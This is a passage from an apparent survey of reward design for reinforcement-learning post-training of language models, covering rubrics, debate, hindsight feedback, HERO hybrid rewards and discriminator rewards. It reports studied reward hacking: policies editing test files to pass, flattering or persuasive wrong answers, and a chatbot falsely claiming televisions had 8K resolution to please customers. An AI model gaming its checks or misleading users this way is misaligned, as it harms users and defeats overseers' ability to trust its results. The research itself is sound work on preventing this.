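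Even without rubrics, the panel's verdicts depended on its instructions, which told it to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A panel with other instructions might have penalized the longer answers less. The panel is also not clearly more accurate than the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which matched a separate set of expert labels about as well as the panel members did. Some of the credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been right. Each setting also had only one training run.

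A rubric makes the standard explicit, so a doctor can read it and object to it, which nobody can do with a reward model's parameters. Each item is also easier to check than the quality of a whole answer. But a trained model still judges whether the answer meets each item, and anything missing from the rubric does not affect the reward. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Gunjal and colleagues included criteria about likely mistakes in their rubrics, but removing those criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score. They suggest that it is hard for a model writing a rubric to predict which mistakes matter.

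Several later papers explore remedies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so that they can tell when a policy begins to exploit those biases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, which makes it harder for a policy to adapt to a fixed list but can't supply a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubrics before training, which could in principle add missing criteria if a person or system can recognise them.

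### Work that is hard for anyone to judge

In the mathematics experiments, the best judge was much stronger than the policy. When the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own answers, the policy's accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 38.8% without that training. A developer whose policy is already the strongest available model has no stronger model to use as a judge. Human experts may not be able to help either if checking a long proof or a large program would take them weeks. A rubric helps only if its items are easier to judge than the whole answer, and an item such as "the proof has no gaps" is no easier to judge than the proof itself.

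One proposal is to have models help the judge by arguing with each other. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story decided which answer was right. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For language model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy.

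Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that training on human approval made a model's wrong answers more convincing, which seems to conflict with this result. But their model argued unopposed, whereas in a debate the other side can point out a false claim. The debaters in this experiment could also support their claims with quotations that a program checked against the story. A judge may have no such evidence when the disagreement is about a new proof or a medical forecast. The debate experiment also tested how well judges choose between two answers, not what a policy would learn if their verdicts became its reward.

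## Which reward suits which task, and how are the two combined?

A checking program and a learned judge each reward only part of what users want, so developers have to match the reward to the task, and they often use both. Verma (2026) describes the learned judge as teaching taste and the program as teaching judgment in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook for people with only a few GPUs. The table compares the two in more detail.

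| | Learned reward | Verified outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks covered | Any task where a judge can compare answers, including writing, advice and conversation | Tasks with a known answer, a test suite or a formal proof, mainly mathematics and code |
| Cost per score | Many judgments in advance, then one run of a neural network per answer | An answer key or tests in advance, then anything from a quick comparison to running a large program |
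| Information per score | A graded score, but no evidence newer than the judgments behind it | Usually 1 bit at most, but new evidence about each rollout |
| Typical error | Overrates wrong answers that look good | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form (mathematics) or accepts faulty programs (code) |
| How optimisation exploits it | Length, flattery, persuasive errors | Special cases, lucky guesses, changes to the tests |
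| Left unrewarded | Whatever judges can't see, such as hidden errors and later consequences | Everything except the result, such as readability, tone and sound reasoning |

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, compared the errors of rule-based checkers and reward models on the same 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to check. The best of three rule-based checkers accepted 68% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, accepted 92% of the correct answers with a pass mark of 1, but also 46% of the wrong ones. With a pass mark of 7, it accepted 62% of the correct answers and 18% of the wrong ones, which was worse than the checker on both measures.

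### Three tasks

Fixing a bug that has tests is close to the ideal task for a reward based on verified outcomes. The tests run the program, which often reveals faults that a reader would miss. But a patch that changes two lines and a complete rewrite get the same reward if both pass, and a model that can edit the tests may pass without fixing anything. A developer would use the tests to reward the result, prevent the model from editing them, and add a learned reward for small, readable patches.

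An explanation of a diagnosis to a patient needs a judge, because a program can't tell whether it is clear or kind. A program can only compare a few facts with the medical record, such as the name of the condition or the dose of a drug. The patient can judge clarity and kindness but usually can't tell whether the explanation is accurate. That takes a doctor, who may not notice wording that confuses patients, so it makes sense to ask both and give each a rubric for what they can judge.

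Gunjal and colleagues prompted the model that wrote their rubrics to mark some criteria as essential, meaning that an answer without them is invalid, but a weighted sum doesn't enforce this. Suppose a warning about a dangerous side effect has a weight of 5 and the other criteria add up to 15. An explanation that omits only the warning scores 15/20, or 0.75. One that includes the warning and meets half of the other criteria by weight scores 12.5/20, or about 0.63. The developer can instead use the warning as a gate, so that any explanation without it scores 0.

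Advice whose result appears months later is the hardest of the three to reward. Suppose someone asks which training course to take for a new career. The model gets its reward before the result exists, so no checker can test it. The person can say how helpful the advice seemed, but that opinion depends on how they expect the course to turn out, and the advice has shaped that expectation.

### Judging advice after its consequences

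Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether it helps to show judges a simulated outcome before they give their feedback. In the main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products, such as televisions. Each product has a price and eight features, which the chatbot can look up but the customer cannot. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asks the chatbot about the products, and then buys one or none. The researchers defined the customer's true utility as follows:

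- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product does not meet the requirement
- the lowest price of any suitable product, divided by the price paid, if it does

If two televisions meet the requirement and cost $1,500 and $1,800, buying the dearer one gives a utility of 0.83.

The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and chose between pairs of chatbot services. It gave immediate feedback by choosing without knowing whether the product met the requirement, and hindsight feedback by choosing after it found out. The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 such comparisons, using either PPO with a reward model or DPO. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

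| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but made bad purchases. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them bought a product that didn't meet their requirement, and that on average they would have been better off buying nothing. During training, satisfaction rose while utility fell. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

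The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who chose products in ten scenarios using answers the chatbots had written in advance. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding. Those who bought a product then learned whether it met the requirement, and participants rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

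| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

Hindsight helps because the chatbot's words can change what customers expect but not what the simulation shows them afterwards. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own model, utility under PPO was still 0.12. But a policy can still exploit an inaccurate simulator. If the simulator overestimates the benefit of one training course, recommending that course earns a high reward, however honestly the chatbot describes it.

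A judge also has to see far enough ahead. Suppose each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before. Liang and colleagues show that feedback after N steps leaves out at most γᴺ⁺¹ of the possible range of total utility. If γ is 0.9, this limit is 11% after 20 steps and 0.5% after 50. If γ is 0.99, the distant future matters much more, and the limit is still 60% after 50 steps.

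These experiments are good evidence that immediate approval can reward harmful advice, but weaker evidence about advice with a delayed result. The product table already lists whether a television has 8K resolution, so a program could have checked that at once. The result of a career choice depends on the economy, the person's health and much else, all of which a simulator would have to predict. Waiting for real results would avoid such predictions, but the feedback would arrive months later, when the developer might already be training a different model.

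### Ranking answers within the checker's groups

When a task has both a checker and a reward model, the simplest way to combine them is to add their scores. The trouble is that a high score from the reward model can then outweigh a failed check. Tao and colleagues developed a method called HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) to prevent this. The checker first divides the answers to a prompt into accepted and rejected ones. The reward model then ranks the answers within each group, and its scores are squeezed into a narrow range:

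accepted: 1 − β + 2β · (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

rejected: −α + 2α · (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Here s is the reward model's score for an answer, and s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores in the answer's group. With α and β both at 0.05, accepted answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the question about primes. Two reach 77, one with its working and one without. The other two reach 78, and one of them explains fluently but wrongly why 1 is a prime. The reward model gives that answer the highest score because of its explanation. The last four columns show each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, under four ways of computing the reward.

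| Answer | Reward model's score | Checker alone | Reward model alone | Average of both | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77, with working | 2 | +0.50 | +0.63 | +0.56 | +0.55 |
| 77, bare | 1 | +0.50 | −0.38 | +0.06 | +0.45 |
| 78, with a fluent explanation | 2.5 | −0.50 | +1.13 | +0.31 | −0.45 |
| 78, bare | 0 | −0.50 | −1.38 | −0.94 | −0.55 |

The reward model alone would reinforce the fluent wrong answer most strongly, and averaging the two rewards would still reinforce it more than the bare correct answer. HERO makes both wrong answers less probable and rewards the correct answer that shows its working more than the bare one.

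HERO also provides a signal when the checker rejects every answer, because the rejected answers still get different scores. The reward model alone then determines which of them training reinforces. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, even these small differences lead to full-sized updates. HERO also doesn't fully correct the checker's mistakes. A correct answer that the checker rejects can't score above 0.05, so training still makes it less probable whenever the group contains an accepted answer.

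Tao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a little supervised tuning on its own correct answers, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time. Each cell gives the model's average accuracy on four tests with answers that are easy to check, then on two with answers that are hard to check. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
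|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4, 54.6 | 58.3, 57.1 | 62.0, 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1, 53.7 | 47.4, 54.2 | 56.8, 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1, 54.0 | 56.1, 58.9 | 58.8, 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average every time. On a second model, OctoThinker-8B, it also beat the better of the two single rewards by 2 to 6 points. Its lead was smallest for Qwen3-4B trained on hard-to-check problems, where the checker seldom accepted anything and HERO depended mostly on the reward model.

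How the scores were combined mattered more than simply having both. Training with a plain weighted sum, at three different weights, gave between 55.9% and 58.7% accuracy on the easy-to-check tests, no real improvement on the 58.3% from the checker alone. Using a reward model with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion made little difference to HERO. Grading the rejected answers helped more than grading the accepted ones, which suggests that much of the benefit came from prompts where the checker alone gave little or no signal.

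Training on the reward model alone was also unstable. In training on problems that are hard to check, the average score it gave kept rising while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, then to almost zero. The table's figures for the reward model are therefore probably from before such a collapse.

A fairer comparison for HERO is a policy rewarded by a language model that checks each answer against the key. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the checker and easy-to-check training problems, this policy reached 58.1% and 62.5%, which reduces HERO's lead on the hard-to-check tests from 9 points to 4. All the experiments used mathematics problems with known answers, and the researchers measured only accuracy. The results therefore show that a reward model can help a policy find correct answers, but not that it can make those answers clearer or more useful.

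### Adding human demonstrations

For qualities such as clarity, developers can use examples of good human work. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell human answers from the policy's. The reward is

r = c · D

where c is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the answer. A failed answer earns nothing, however human it looks.

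If ρ is how often a feature appears in human answers and π is how often it appears in the policy's, the best possible discriminator gives an answer with that feature the score

D = ρ / (ρ + π)

If people rewrite the whole program in 2% of their bug fixes and the policy does so in 50%, a rewrite has a D of 0.02/0.52, or 0.04, and a smaller patch has a D of 0.98/1.48, or 0.66. When both pass the tests, the smaller patch receives about 17 times as much reward. As the policy's frequencies approach people's, both scores approach 0.5 and the reward stops favoring either kind of fix. Because the policy receives less reward for anything it does much more often than people do, this method also counteracts the tendency of reinforcement learning to make a model's answers more alike.

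Damani and colleagues tried this on three tasks, using models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The second column shows the results of training with the check alone.

| Task | Check alone | Check and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in Python programs | Rewrote programs from scratch, despite instructions not to | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as people's |
| Writing stories | Over 50% of stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and 30% were overwritten | Win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, with more varied and human-like stories |
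| Arithmetic puzzles with a test file the model could change | Cheated by changing the test file in over 96% of answers | Accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and cheating was about 1% |

In the first two tasks, the check rewarded bug-fixing accuracy and the story model's win rate. Adding demonstrations to the check left accuracy unchanged and lowered the win rate only slightly. Demonstrations without a check kept the bug fixes small but didn't make them more accurate.

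Only the bug-fixing task combined a true verified outcome with human demonstrations. For the stories, a language model did the checking by comparing each story with a human one. For the puzzles, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations and cheated in a tenth of them. The policy's cheating increased at around step 30, but the discriminator still brought it back down to almost nothing, probably because cheating had become far more common in the policy's answers than in the demonstrations.

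The puzzles also show why the researchers multiplied the two rewards. If the rewards are added, a cheating answer with a D close to 0 still gets about 1, and an honest failure with a D of 0.9 gets 0.9. If they are multiplied, both answers get about 0, so only an honest success gets a high reward. In the experiments, adding the rewards worked about as well as multiplying them for bug fixing but much worse for the puzzles.

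A KL penalty for diverging from a model tuned on the demonstrations was a poor substitute. Even with the largest coefficient the researchers tried, 0.01, the policy cheated on more than 96% of the puzzles. They point out that a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one, so the divergence between them can be small.

The discriminator can base its output on the wrong feature. When it was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories kept rising and falling during training. Giving it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier, but the developer then has to decide what the descriptions include. Damani and colleagues reduced the instability of this kind of training but did not eliminate it. The method also rewards resemblance to human writing, so a style that readers would like better than the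 human examples would earn a lower reward.

### Published recipes

HERO and the discriminator combine two rewards for the same answer. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a model trained mostly with different rewards for different prompts, in stages that alternated between supervised tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Training | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervised tuning | Thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style |
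| 2 | Reinforcement learning | Rules for correct answers, plus a reward for reasoning in one language |
| 3 | Supervised tuning | Selected model answers to reasoning problems, plus data for writing and other tasks |
| 4, first 1,300 steps | Reinforcement learning | Rules and the language reward |
| 4, last 400 steps | Reinforcement learning | The same, plus reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on general prompts |

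The language reward is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language, so reasoning with 90% of its words in that language earns 0.9. The developers added this to the other rewards. Adding it is less risky than adding a reward model's score, because the share can never exceed 1. If a correct answer earns 1 for accuracy, a wrong answer can't score higher through language alone.

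The reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. The preferences came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, not directly from people. It compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long ones. A second reward model, for harmlessness, was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

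The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary that the user reads, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. The harmlessness reward model scored both the summary and the reasoning, because either can contain harmful content.

The reward models were active for less than a quarter of the last stage. The developers write that more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking, which fits the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* interprets the order differently, saying that the earlier stages had to establish the model's reasoning before developers could safely add learned rewards. Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different advice. If reward hacking is the only problem, developers could use the reward models briefly at any stage, but if reasoning is fragile at first, they have to add them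 late.

Other developers also reward more than correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists style, consistency and the length of the reasoning or answer as further things to reward, citing 2026 reports from Microsoft AI and Xiaomi. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a mixture much like R1's, with checks for problems that have a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The mixture did better than either reward alone. The survey also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

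A single rubric can also contain both kinds of criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), some criteria have a definite value that a program can check, while others require judgment. The judge model extracts the value from the answer for the first kind and assigns credit for the second. Because models of moderate size often make mistakes with such complicated instructions, the researchers first trained the judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for using the right format and for matching the correct values and credits.

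Each of those "correct" credits was the median of the credits that several stronger models gave when they applied the rubric independently. If three models give an answer credits of 0, 1 and 1 for a criterion, the judge has to give 1. As with ensembles of reward models, this doesn't remove errors that most of the models share.
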